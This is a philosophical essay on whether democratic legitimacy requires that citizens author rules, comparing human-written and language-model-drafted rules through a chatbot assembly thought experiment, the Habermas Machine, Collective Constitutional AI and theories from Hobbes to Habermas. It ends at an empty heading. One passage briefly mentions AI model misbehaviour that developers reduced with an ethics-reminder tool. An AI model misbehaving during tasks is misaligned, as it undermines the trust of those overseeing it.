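# Whether democratic legitimacy requires that citizens author the rules

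## Two ways to draft a rule, and the argument about authorship

A rule has democratic legitimacy when a community may rightly impose it on people because of how those people took part in making it. This differs from being wise or fair, since a clumsy tax passed by a free vote may well have democratic legitimacy, while a sensible tax that a general decrees at gunpoint lacks it. A tradition in political philosophy that goes back at least to Jean-Jacques Rousseau in the eighteenth century explains this legitimacy through authorship, holding that a law binds free people only if they have, in some sense, given it to themselves.

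People working in that tradition now have to consider a new kind of drafter, the language model. This is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and it can turn many written opinions into draft rules within seconds. People can then rank the drafts, criticise them and approve one. Researchers have tried this on questions of public policy. Companies that train chatbots to follow written principles have also asked members of the public what those principles should be. If a machine drafts a rule and people approve it, whether the rule is their own depends on what counts as authorship. A further question is whether legitimacy requires authorship.

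### An assembly sets a rule for a chatbot

Suppose a country has held a close referendum and the losing side disputes the count. People keep asking the government's public chatbot who won and whether the count was honest. The electoral commission does not want its engineers to decide how the chatbot should reply, so it picks 100 residents by lot and asks them to set a rule. Political scientists call this a mini-public, a small group of citizens that deliberates on behalf of a larger public.

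Some of the residents want the chatbot to give only the certified result. Others want it to describe the allegations of fraud as well, and a few want it to decline to answer and point to the commission's website.

Version A is a human-authored approach, meaning that participants write the candidate statements, which are sentences that could serve as the rule. Anyone may submit one, everyone votes, and the statement with the widest support wins. Suppose a retired postal worker submits the winning statement: "State the certified result, name the body that certified it, and mention any court challenge still open."

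Version B is a model-generated approach, in which a language model, rather than anyone in the assembly, writes the candidate statements. Each participant types a paragraph of opinion, and the model turns the hundred paragraphs into several candidates. The participants rank these, criticise the leading one and approve a revised draft. Suppose the approved text matches the postal worker's sentence word for word, so that the two versions differ in process but not in wording.

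The chatbot then behaves identically under both versions, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how the assembly arrived at the words. But version A involves less self-authorship than it seems to, because only one of the 100 participants composed the winning sentence. The other 99 voted on a sentence somebody else had written, which is roughly what everybody did in version B. The millions of people outside the assembly who will question the chatbot and have to live with its answers neither wrote nor approved anything.

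The argument depends on what it means to endorse, ratify or author a text. To endorse a text is to approve it after considering it, whoever wrote it. To ratify a text is to perform the formal act, such as a vote, that gives it its force. A person can endorse a rule that never goes to a vote, or vote for a rule without having thought about it. Authorship is harder to define. In the plainest sense, a text's author is whoever composed its words, which makes the postal worker the author in version A. But people also call someone the author of a policy or plan if that person's will or effort brought it about. Democratic theorists who want citizens to author the law rarely mean that citizens should write its wording themselves.

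### The argument in three premises

The case against version B fits into a few lines:

1. A rule is democratically legitimate only if the people it binds are its authors.
2. Endorsing a text that one did not write is not the same as authoring it.
3. In a model-generated process, people only endorse.

Therefore the rules that come out of model-generated processes lack democratic legitimacy.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the members of the assembly in version B did not author their rule. It follows from premise 1, the authorship condition, that the rule lacks democratic legitimacy. The argument is valid as long as "author" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise or show that the word changes its meaning.

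Some philosophers reject the authorship condition and base legitimacy on something else, such as citizens' power to amend or throw out what officials produce. Others accept the condition but deny premise 2, because they think a person can make a text her own by adopting it, as a client does with a contract her lawyer drafted. The dispute over premise 3 is about the word "only". The participants in version B supplied opinions and criticisms as well as approval, and it is not obvious whether supplying material for a text counts as helping to write it.

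Premises 1 and 2 are not about machines. If true, they count just as much against a rule that a civil servant drafts and the voters approve in a referendum. Premise 3 is the first about machines. It is partly a claim about how particular processes work, and there are documented cases to examine.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Version B closely resembles a real system. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described a system of language models that they built at Google DeepMind and tested with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It acts much like a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute privately and then proposes terms that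 all of them might accept.

A round lasts about 15 minutes and deals with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The group usually has five members. Each member first has five minutes to write an opinion privately, in 10 to 200 words. The average opinion was 65 words long, and people typically gave reasons for their position.

A generative model takes the opinions and writes many possible "group statements" meant to express common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example. A separate personalised reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how far that member would agree with each draft. The system converts these predictions into one ranking per member and holds a simulated election among the drafts. Only drafts that do well in it reach the group, so the participants never see most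 of them.

The Schulze method is one suitable voting rule for this election. It compares the drafts in pairs and counts how many rankings place draft X above draft Y. Sometimes the results run in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The method then compares chains of victories from one draft to another, scores each chain by its narrowest victory, and favours the draft with the stronger chain. The DeepMind researchers wanted a rule under which near-copies of a draft do not split its support. This matters more here than in an ordinary election, because a model that writes dozens of statements from the same five paragraphs is likely to produce many near-copies.

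The members then rate how strongly they endorse each statement and how good its argument is, and rank the statements by how much they agree with them. The same voting rule, now applied to real rankings, picks a winner. Each member writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the earlier winner to write new drafts, which the members rate and rank as before. Finally, they choose between the winners of the two ballots. They know throughout that an algorithm wrote the statements.

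The researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse. They fine-tuned an existing language model, meaning they trained it further for this particular task. The generative model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings. A clerk who writes up a meeting tries to record what people said, whereas this system searches for wording that people will approve. The 2026 paper describes the system's statements as "intended for approval by the involved parties". High approval is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that the members would have written anything similar themselves.

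Replacing the machine with a person would not have changed the members' position very much. In one experiment, the researchers formed groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator and write statements that competed with the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements somewhat more often, but whichever statement won, the other five members were approving words they had not written. If premise 2 is a problem for the Habermas Machine, it is also a problem for human mediators.

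The participants nonetheless contributed a good deal to these texts. Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of meaning to place every opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions. It is reassuring that the machine mostly stayed within the positions people brought to it, but this measure leaves out much of what a drafter decides, such as which reasons to mention, what to put first, and which qualification to drop.

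Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design reduces human participation to generating and evaluating political opinions. This describes the steps accurately and comes close to premise 3, but doesn't quite reach it, since generating opinions is more than endorsing. Palomo Hernández also points out that the participants did not choose what to discuss. A language model wrote the questions from a small set of examples, and the researchers vetted them to avoid provoking offensive comments, which left about 5,500. The 100 residents in the chatbot case also receive their question from someone else. But this objection applies more to the experiments than to the method, since an assembly could bring its own question to a machine of this kind.

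Version B at full size would go beyond what the researchers tested, which was groups of up to five. They expect newer models, which can take in far more text at once, to handle hundreds of people, but they did not test this. The machine also does not check facts, which could be serious in a dispute over a referendum count. If much of the assembly believed a false story about missing ballots, nothing in the procedure would keep it out of the draft. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts for this reason. The researchers did run a virtual assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, over three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, but they left out the expert testimony and the fact-finding. The resulting statements also had no legal force, so members endorsed them without ratifying them.

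### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained Claude by a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which the developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". A grader model then compares pairs of possible answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and these choices are used to train the chatbot. Anthropic's own employees had put together the constitution then in use. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives the developers' outsized role in choosing the values as a reason for the experiment.

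Organisers and journalists described the project in terms of public authorship from the beginning. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* raised the possibility of training a model on a constitution "collectively designed by the public". Axios went further in its headline, *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) list the decisions they took at each stage, which makes it unusually easy to trace what the public did and what others did before and after. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography. To pass the screening questions, participants had to have recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family, because people without that background had submitted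 off-topic statements in the pilots.

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. The organisers had already entered 21 seed statements as examples of suitable contributions, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. One seed read "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". In pilots without seeds, people had been confused about what to write.

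Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference to the outcome, because only the earliest voters were likely to see many of them. This is plausible for direct exposure but less convincing for imitation, since early participants could have copied the seeds' style and subjects, and later participants could have copied the early participants.

Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all available statements if there were fewer, before they could write their own. The organisers added this requirement to reduce duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. By the organisers' count, the average was 34 votes per person, only slightly above the 30 normally required to submit a statement.

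The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance, and cut them from 1,127 to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and statements that seemed irrelevant or technically infeasible. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a principle in a constitution cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything. Where they could, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users".

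To decide which statements would enter the constitution, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in every group *g*:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

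A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other support scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If everyone in one group supports a statement but only half of the other group does, it scores 0.5, no matter how much larger the first group is. In the chatbot assembly, a rule that everyone on the winning side wanted but only half of the losing side could accept would score poorly, even with a comfortable majority behind it.

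The researchers based their cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution. By their count it contained 95 distinct ideas, so they accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This set the minimum score at 0.723, which the 90-and-80 statement would just have missed. They matched the number because they had not changed the training method and expected it to work more reliably on a constitution of familiar length and density. But this meant that the company's text determined how much the public's text could contain. The statements that fell short included "AI should be an ordained minister", which few people liked, and a pair of opposed statements on whether collective welfare or individual liberty should come first, which divided the two groups.

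Next, two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, three people independently merged the ones that overlapped, and both teams settled their disagreements by consensus. They then rewrote the results as instructions for the grader model. For example, they combined three public statements, on racist or sexist remarks, on encouraging racism, and on discrimination by race or sexual preference, into one principle under which the grader picks the response that does these things least. The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own, according to Anthropic (2023). About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped.

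Anthropic had considered quoting the participants' statements unchanged, in principles that would have required the grader to choose the response most consistent with a given statement. It noted that this would have avoided too much editorialising but departed from the style of constitution it knew to work. It chose to reword the statements to make training reliable, which weakened the participants' claim to have written the result.

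In Collective Constitutional AI, the Americans on Polis wrote a large part of the raw text, which researchers then selected, merged and rephrased. Training went ahead without anyone asking the participants to vote on the 75 finished principles or say whether they endorsed them. Members of a Habermas Machine group do not write the final text, but they see it and choose it. For premise 3, Collective Constitutional AI therefore comes closer to authorship if that means composing the words, while the Habermas Machine comes closer if it means having the final say over them.

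Part of the difficulty is that drafting consists of several jobs, and each carries some proposal power, the influence that comes from choosing which texts others may accept or reject. In the Habermas Machine, this power lies mostly with the two models and the people who trained them, though participants regain a little of it through their critiques. On Polis, participants had a good share, and the rest lay with the organisers who wrote the seeds, the moderators, and whoever decided that 95 ideas were enough. Version A, in which 100 people write sentences and the most popular one becomes the rule unchanged, is simpler than the real exercise that most resembles it.

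### Who has drafted the rules since then

Anthropic tested its public constitution on small models from 2023, and DeepMind built its mediator on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Since then, AI developers have asked many more people for their views, but in the main exercises of 2025 and 2026 they did not ask members of the public to write candidate rules.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025, after pilot studies with around 1,000 people, it published the results of a larger effort. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria for a good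 answer and wrote criteria of their own, but they did not comment on the Spec itself.

OpenAI then had to get from these judgements to changes in a rulebook. It built a "Model Spec Ranker", a model that ranked the same four responses by applying the Spec as written, and it looked for places where the Ranker and the participants disagreed. From there it tried two routes:

- On the automated route, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed amendments to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Ranker's choices closer to the participants'.
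- On the human-led route, a researcher read through the responses and proposed amendments, and a model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each one, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread their wishes, and that a process with many automated parts may not confer enough legitimacy. By the standard of the three-premise argument, this exercise ranks below version B, in which participants at least approve the text. Here they supplied evidence about their preferences, and other people and a model drew rules from it.

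OpenAI normally drafts the Model Spec internally. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose changes, dozens have contributed text directly, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things that prompt revisions.

Anthropic took a similar approach with its current constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the older list of principles with a long description of the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude. Its author list names five people, then "several Claude models", then many other contributors, but does not include the general public. The acknowledgements thank external reviewers.

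The company has still consulted outsiders. By May 2026 it had held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* it said it hoped these "might inform" the content of the constitution, among other things. At least one discussion, about how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience, led Anthropic's researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. They measured less misbehaviour with the tool in several internal tests. The people in that discussion influenced how a model behaves without drafting or approving any of its rules.

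The largest exercises have required less of participants. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries took part in a separate survey. In July the company invited the public to send in hard questions and promised to report on what it was doing about them. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) includes "Who decides the rules for AI?" among its sample questions. A company can learn what worries people from a survey of this kind, but respondents don't get a candidate statement to vote on, let alone one to write, so even premise 3 would overstate their part.

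Outside the large companies, *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) takes version B much further, with a public online platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It then joins debates by itself on a schedule the user sets, writes the user's opinion, ranks the candidate statements, and adds its own if it judges that an important position is missing. The Schulze method determines the winner. By the time of the report, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

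Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has produced, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. But they do not have to be present for a deliberation, or even know it is happening. The agents also tend to sound alike. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase, so it is doubtful how much of each text came from the user. If the chatbot assembly worked like this, it could adopt its rule about the referendum before any of its 100 members had read a draft.

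## What it means to be the author of a law

The absent members of such an assembly did not write their rule, but someone might still call them its authors because they sent the agents and agreed to accept the result. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which proposes letting the public ratify the principles that govern AI systems, uses the word in a similarly broad sense when it says the ratified principles have the force of "popular authorship".

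A person can be the author of a law in at least four ways. She may have written its words, authorised whoever made it, or willed what it requires, or she may be in a position to regard it as her own. She can be its author in one of these ways but not the others, and the chatbot assembly is a good example.

### Composing the words

Composing is hard to define, though it sounds like the simplest of the four. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) rejects the idea that a text's author is whoever wrote it down, since nobody becomes the author of the Bible by copying it out. Its looser definition is that an author is whoever produced the relevant aspects of a text without merely reproducing them, and the kind of text determines which aspects are relevant. Two people can therefore both be authors of a scientific paper when one supplies the ideas and the other the sentences.

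In a rule for a chatbot, unlike in a poem, what the chatbot has to do surely matters more than the exact wording, although the two become hard to separate once people argue about what the rule covers. In version A, the retired postal worker came up with both the substance and the wording. In version B, the model chose the wording, but some of the substance came from the residents. If 15 of them had asked in their paragraphs for the chatbot to name the certifying body, and the model put this into the draft, they have some claim to that clause. A resident who wanted the chatbot to decline to answer has no such claim in either version.

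### Authorising another's act

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguishes the actor, who speaks or acts for someone else, from the author, who "owneth" those words and actions. When an ambassador signs a treaty for a king, the ambassador is the actor and the king is the author, even if the king wrote none of it. Hobbes applies the same distinction to government. A crowd becomes a single political body when each member authorises the same representative, and each is then an author of whatever the representative does within the authority given. If the members set no limits, they are authors of everything the sovereign does, including making laws they hate. Hobbes infers in chapter 18 that a subject who complains of injury by the sovereign is complaining of something he himself authored.

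People still use "author" this way to settle who is responsible for a text. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill on regulating AI. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, the legal philosophers Rabanos and Spaić (2026) quote the bill's statement that any errors belong to "its human authors" and not to the language model. Hobbes would have agreed. He thought that a bridge or a hospital could have a representative but could not be an author, because an inanimate thing has no authority to give.

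By this standard, the residents authored their rule in both version A and version B, because each time they adopted it by a procedure whose result they had agreed to accept. The millions of people outside the assembly may also be authors, if they authorised the electoral commission and the commission set up the assembly. But they would still be authors if the commission had skipped the assembly and let its engineers write the rule.

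Democrats find Hobbes's sense of authorship too weak because it does not even require people to authorise their ruler freely. In chapter 20 he argues that people who submit to a conqueror because they fear death authorise him just as fully as people who choose a sovereign by agreement. If a general takes power and decrees a tax at gunpoint, the people who gave in to him have, in Hobbes's sense, authored the tax. Democrats appeal to authorship to explain what is wrong with the general's tax and right about one that passes in a free vote, and unlimited authorisation cannot explain this. If a democrat adds conditions, for example that people authorise one particular text after reading it and with a real chance to refuse, then those conditions explain the legitimacy, and they come from a different idea of authorship.

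### Willing what the law requires

Rousseau rejects the kind of transfer that Hobbes describes. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argues that people can hand over power but not will, so nobody else can will on a citizen's behalf. In his view, the law that free people give themselves comes from the whole people, applies to the whole people, and expresses the general will. The general will is roughly the will that citizens share for the common good, as distinct from the sum of their private interests.

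It is hard to see how citizens who voted against a law could have authored it. Rousseau replies that citizens voting on a law are asked whether it agrees with the general will, not whether they like it. In his view, those who lose the vote learn that they were mistaken about the general will, and they still obey their own will when they obey the law. This is hard to accept, since the majority could be mistaken instead. Rousseau concedes that his reply works only while the majority still aims at the common good.

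If the general will can differ from the count of votes, someone may claim to know the general will without counting. McCormick (2026), in *Rousseau, Schmitt, and the Legitimization of Minoritarian “Democracy”*, traces a common defence of authoritarian takeovers to Rousseau and the twentieth-century German jurist Carl Schmitt. The defence is that an enlightened or committed minority expresses the common good better than a mere majority does. Software that predicts what people will endorse raises a milder form of this worry. If anyone treated the result of the Habermas Machine's simulated election as the group's decision, a forecast would replace the group's will. The real ballot held afterwards prevents this, but only for the drafts that reach it.

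For Rousseau, it hardly matters who drafts a law. He has an outsider, the lawgiver, draft a new state's laws without any power to enact them. In both versions the residents could will the rule by voting for it. Rousseau would object to both because only 100 people voted on a rule for millions. He might prefer version B in one respect, because people type their opinions alone. He thought the general will would emerge most reliably if well-informed citizens made up their minds without communicating with one another, since this would keep factions from forming.

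Immanuel Kant kept the idea of a people's united will but did not require a vote. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he treats the social contract as an idea of reason, so nobody need ever have signed one. It obliges lawmakers to pass only laws to which a whole people could agree. A law that gives one class hereditary privileges fails this test, because the people it excludes could not agree to it. A proportional war tax on everyone meets it, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary, but the tax would fail if officials charged some landowners and exempted others of the same standing. Kant adds that if a people could agree to a law, they have a duty to regard it as just, even if they would probably refuse when asked.

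A monarch can apply Kant's test alone, because it depends only on what a law says. The rules in versions A and B match word for word, so the test gives the same result for both. The same rule would also pass if an engineer had written it unaided. Anyone who thinks it matters how the assembly arrived at its rule needs to add something to the test.

### Regarding the law as one's own

Habermas added actual participation. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, he starts from his discourse principle, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse, where reasons move people rather than threats or rank. He adds that a legitimate law must be able to win the agreement of all citizens in a lawmaking procedure that itself has a legal basis.

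The word "could" makes this sound like Kant again. But Habermas also makes a claim about authorship, in two passages that the legal scholar Gerstenberg quotes in *Radical democracy and the rule of law*. Habermas argues that self-legislation requires that the law's addressees, the people who have to obey it, "can at the same time understand themselves as authors". He adds that they can have a "correct understanding" of the legal order as their own creation only by participating in politically autonomous lawmaking.

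The word "correct" matters because a dictatorship could use good propaganda to make people see themselves as authors. Habermas requires that the belief be true, and participation makes it true. Citizens do not have to think of themselves as authors every time they obey, and the law even allows them to obey without giving anyone their reasons, but they must be able to think of themselves that way and be right.

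It is not obvious why Habermas needs participation, given that the discourse principle asks only what people could accept. Frank Michelman, an American constitutional scholar, takes up this question in a review essay for Boston Review. He points out that hypothetical agreement is a test of a law's content, and that an elite institution might be better at finding laws everyone could accept than a procedure giving everyone an equal part. He then considers two ways of closing this gap, and finds that neither works:

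- Perhaps people are free only if they approve their basic laws on reflection. But each of them could do that separately, by deciding that some philosopher had got the principles right.
- Perhaps everyone has a moral right to an equal part in making the basic laws. But then somebody must have established this right by reasoning, before any vote, and democratic procedure is no longer the only source of legitimacy.

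On Michelman's reading, Habermas relies instead on the claim that nobody can judge reliably, without talking to everyone affected, whether they could all accept a law, partly because people work out what they need by discussing it. If most people accept a law after an adequate debate, this is evidence that everyone could accept it under ideal conditions. The evidence may mislead, but it is good enough to justify enforcing the law.

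If Michelman is right, how well a procedure acquaints people with one another's reasons matters more than who writes the text. Version A does not do well by this measure, since its residents only submit sentences and vote. In version B, each resident writes a whole paragraph, which leaves room for reasons, but the others see those reasons only in the form the model gives them.

Michelman also finds the theory circular. Whether a country may ban hate speech is a question for democratic debate, but it is also a question about what counts as a proper democratic debate, so nobody can tell whether the debate was adequate without already having answered that question. Habermas knows about the circularity and seems to welcome it, describing the rule of law as a "spiraling self-application of law". The chatbot assembly has the same problem, because its rule will affect what citizens learn about a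 disputed referendum, and therefore any later debate about the rule.

Habermas thinks citizens can help legitimate laws without drafting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes how private people who discuss public affairs generate what he called communicative power, which can legitimate what the state does if officials' power is tied to it. He describes citizens as laying siege to the political system without trying to conquer it. Gerstenberg objects that Habermas plays down the deliberation that already goes on inside institutions such as courts and agencies. Gerstenberg also asks who the "self" in self-legislation is, since Habermas recognises no people that exists before the law and speaks instead of "subjectless forms of communication". This is a weakness in a theory of authorship, because it is hard to say what makes a law the citizens' own work if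 it emerges from countless conversations and no one in particular wills it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the more practical demand that public authorship of AI rules be "credible rather than ceremonial". It recommends representative mini-publics, balanced briefings, moderated deliberation and transparent decision rules. Both versions of the chatbot assembly have a mini-public chosen by lot and could easily publish their decision rule. But neither includes briefings or moderated discussion, so a critic could call both ceremonial.

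### Whether the composer must have intentions

Another objection to version B is that a machine means nothing by what it writes. Many legal philosophers hold that a text becomes law only because an authority intends it to, and that interpreting a law means looking for what its maker intended. If they are right and language models have no intentions, a text that a model composed might not be a rule.

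Rabanos and Spaić test this view against a real case. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire measure that the 35-member council had adopted. He had typed a 49-word prompt and received a full draft, with justifications, within seconds. His colleagues did not know that ChatGPT had written the measure when they voted. Rosário said that if he had told them, the proposal would not have come to a vote.

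Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three intentions a lawmaker can have. "Type intention" is the intention to make a law of some kind, "token intention" is the intention to make a law with particular content, and "causal intention" is the intention to change how people behave. Rosário wanted to make a law and wanted it to have effects, but in their view the wording did not come from a token intention, because the machine had produced it.

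The residents in version B seem to have a better claim to authorship than Rosário. They criticised a draft and approved a revision, so they at least intended to adopt this particular text. Human legislators may not intend much more than that. Rabanos and Spaić discuss the work of Francesca Poggi, a philosopher of law, who argues that members of a legislature share an intention to follow a procedure and accept the resulting text as law, but share no intention about exactly what the text means.

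Rabanos and Spaić conclude that law does not need an intending author, and they end with a story. A tribe with no formal rules finds a book of prescriptions and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chieftain uses the book to settle disputes, and the children learn from it how to behave. Then a member of the tribe comes upon a thousand cats walking on a thousand typewriters, and a person who copies out whatever looks sensible and binds it into books. The member returns and announces that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić disagree because the tribe uses and recognises the book as law.

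Rabanos and Spaić took their evidence that models lack intentions from systems of 2023 and 2024, but their argument barely relies on it. If a text can be law without an intending author, it can be law whether or not newer models have intentions. A more serious limit is that the argument addresses only what can count as law. They leave open whether people should accept machine-made law, and a dictator's decrees would also pass their test.

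The story is still useful for thinking about authorship because of the meeting. If the chieftain had imposed the book without a meeting, the rules would be just as much law, but the tribe would have a much weaker claim to have given them to itself. The cats intended nothing in either case, so the difference comes entirely from what the tribe did with the text.

Even if a machine's lack of intentions does not matter, people who draft with it may owe something to others. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, applies Habermas's theory to language models and concludes that they can author original texts without being full participants in discussion, because the models share no life with other speakers and cannot take responsibility for their claims. People who use them must therefore disclose the machine's part and check what it asserts. Rosário did not disclose the machine's part. The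 Habermas Machine's users know that an algorithm writes the statements, but the procedure includes no check on them.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, question the assumptions about authorship and language behind much of the alarm over machine writing. Such criticism often targets logocentrism, the idea that writing gets its meaning and authority from a speaker who stands behind it. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel argues that language models show the limits of this idea but do not mean the end of writing.

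Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, replies to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel that democratic institutions cannot work without two kinds of author. The first is a fictional author, such as the People, in whose name the institutions act. This author never wrote anything, but democratically accountable interpreters sustain the fiction. The second kind is human authors, whose reading and writing keep the society's basic texts open to change. Becker considers co-authorship with a machine an illusion, because the two sides are so unequal, and expects it to weaken people's engagement with the texts they live under. Becker concludes that language models should be confined to auxiliary functions.

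Version B doesn't affect the fictional author, since the assembly can still adopt its rule in the name of the public. But the only human writing left is a paragraph of opinion and a critique. Correcting the residents' grammar would clearly be auxiliary, but writing dozens of candidate rules and choosing which ones the residents see is much less clearly so. Becker's argument is about habits, though, so it is stronger against a country that drafts all its rules this way than against a single assembly.

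### The strictest version

All of these views allow someone other than the citizens to make the law, at least in some circumstances. Reiter, in *The Authorship Principle* (2026), allows much less. Reiter defines democracy as collective authorship, the shared capacity of people who live under laws to take part in making them. Elections do not give citizens this capacity, Reiter argues, because electing a representative separates them from the power to make law. The result is heteronomy, or living under rules made by others. Rousseau similarly thought the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament.

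Reiter bases the right to make a law on exposure to its consequences, and adds that people whom a law does not affect must not exercise binding authority over it. This rule does not exclude the assembly's members, since they can expect to use the chatbot like everyone else. It would exclude a language model, which will never have to live with the outcome of a referendum. But a draft that the assembly can reject does not bind anyone, so the rule does not clearly apply to a model that only drafts.

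The assembly has more difficulty meeting the demand that everyone who lives under a rule be able to take part in making it. Choosing 100 people by lot avoids an election, but under both versions millions of others still have no part in the decision. Most of the law in every large country also fails Reiter's principle. Reiter accepts this, and argues from historical cases and current policy that modern systems concentrate authority in people whom the law hardly affects. But anyone who uses the principle against version B in particular cannot also present an elected parliament as the better alternative.

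*Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation* proposes a weaker requirement. It argues that policy in liberal societies favours a small social and economic elite, and that ordinary citizens need some "authorial" power to make law, in addition to the editorial power that earlier reformers wanted them to have. The two versions differ here because all 100 residents in version A could have put a sentence of their own to the vote, while nobody in version B could.

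### Where premise 2 holds

According to premise 2, endorsing a text one did not write is not the same as authoring it. If authoring means composing, this is plainly true, but premise 1 becomes very hard to believe, because almost no one has composed any of the laws they live under. Premise 1 would also count against version A almost as heavily as against version B.

If authoring means authorising, premise 2 is false wherever people endorse a text through a binding vote. It is still true where endorsement has no formal force, as in the Habermas Machine's groups, because that endorsement gave nobody any authority. If authoring means willing in Rousseau's sense, premise 2 is also false, as long as the citizens themselves vote on the text and ask whether it serves the common good. Kant's test doesn't support the premise, because whether a whole people could agree to a law doesn't depend on who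 endorsed or wrote it.

Reiter's principle makes premise 2 true when people can only accept or reject what others have made, as in most referendums. Habermas's sense is the most promising one for critics of version B, because it makes both of the first two premises plausible. People who say yes to a finished text without having taken part in discussing it would be wrong to think of themselves as its authors, and so would the residents in version A who only voted for the postal worker's sentence. Whether the residents in version B were authors in Habermas's sense depends on whether giving opinions and criticisms counts as taking part in making the rule.

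## Approving a text that someone else wrote

Someone else usually writes the text of a law, and citizens or their representatives approve it, yet people still call such laws their own. If approving a law cannot make people its authors, then few peoples have authored their laws. This is the strongest case against premise 2, and it relies on practices much older than language models.

The argument would prove little if calling a law "ours" were only a figure of speech. So it matters what the people did in each case besides approving the law, especially whether they chose its aim and whether they could change its wording.

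### Rousseau's lawgiver

One precedent is Rousseau's lawgiver, an outsider who drafts a new state's laws but cannot enact them. In *The Social Contract* (book II, chapter 7, titled "The Legislator" in the Standard Ebooks edition), Rousseau writes that the ideal drafter would be an intelligence that understands every human passion but feels none of them, "wholly unrelated to our nature". Real states must rely on exceptional people instead, preferably ones with no power over those they draft for. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave his country laws, and most Greek towns asked foreigners to write theirs.

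Rousseau holds that the people could not give the lawgiver the right to enact laws even if they wanted to. Only the general will can bind them, and nobody can be sure that a drafter's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. He cites the decemvirs, ten magistrates who drew up laws for Rome in the fifth century BC. They told the Romans that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent, and urged them to author for themselves the laws that were to make them happy.

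The Romans in this speech become authors by consenting, which is impossible according to premise 2. They do very little else, since the lawgiver chooses both the aims and the words, and Rousseau mentions no stage at which the people might amend them.

The same chapter contains a reason to doubt such consent. Rousseau thinks that a new people cannot follow the lawgiver's reasons, because good laws have not yet taught them to care about the common good. The lawgiver therefore persuades them "without convincing" them, by attributing the laws to the gods. Citizens who vote for a code because they believe a god wrote it have consented to it without judging it. Residents who approved a machine's draft because they thought the machine was impartial, or cleverer than they were, would be in a similar position.

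### Two girls and a cake

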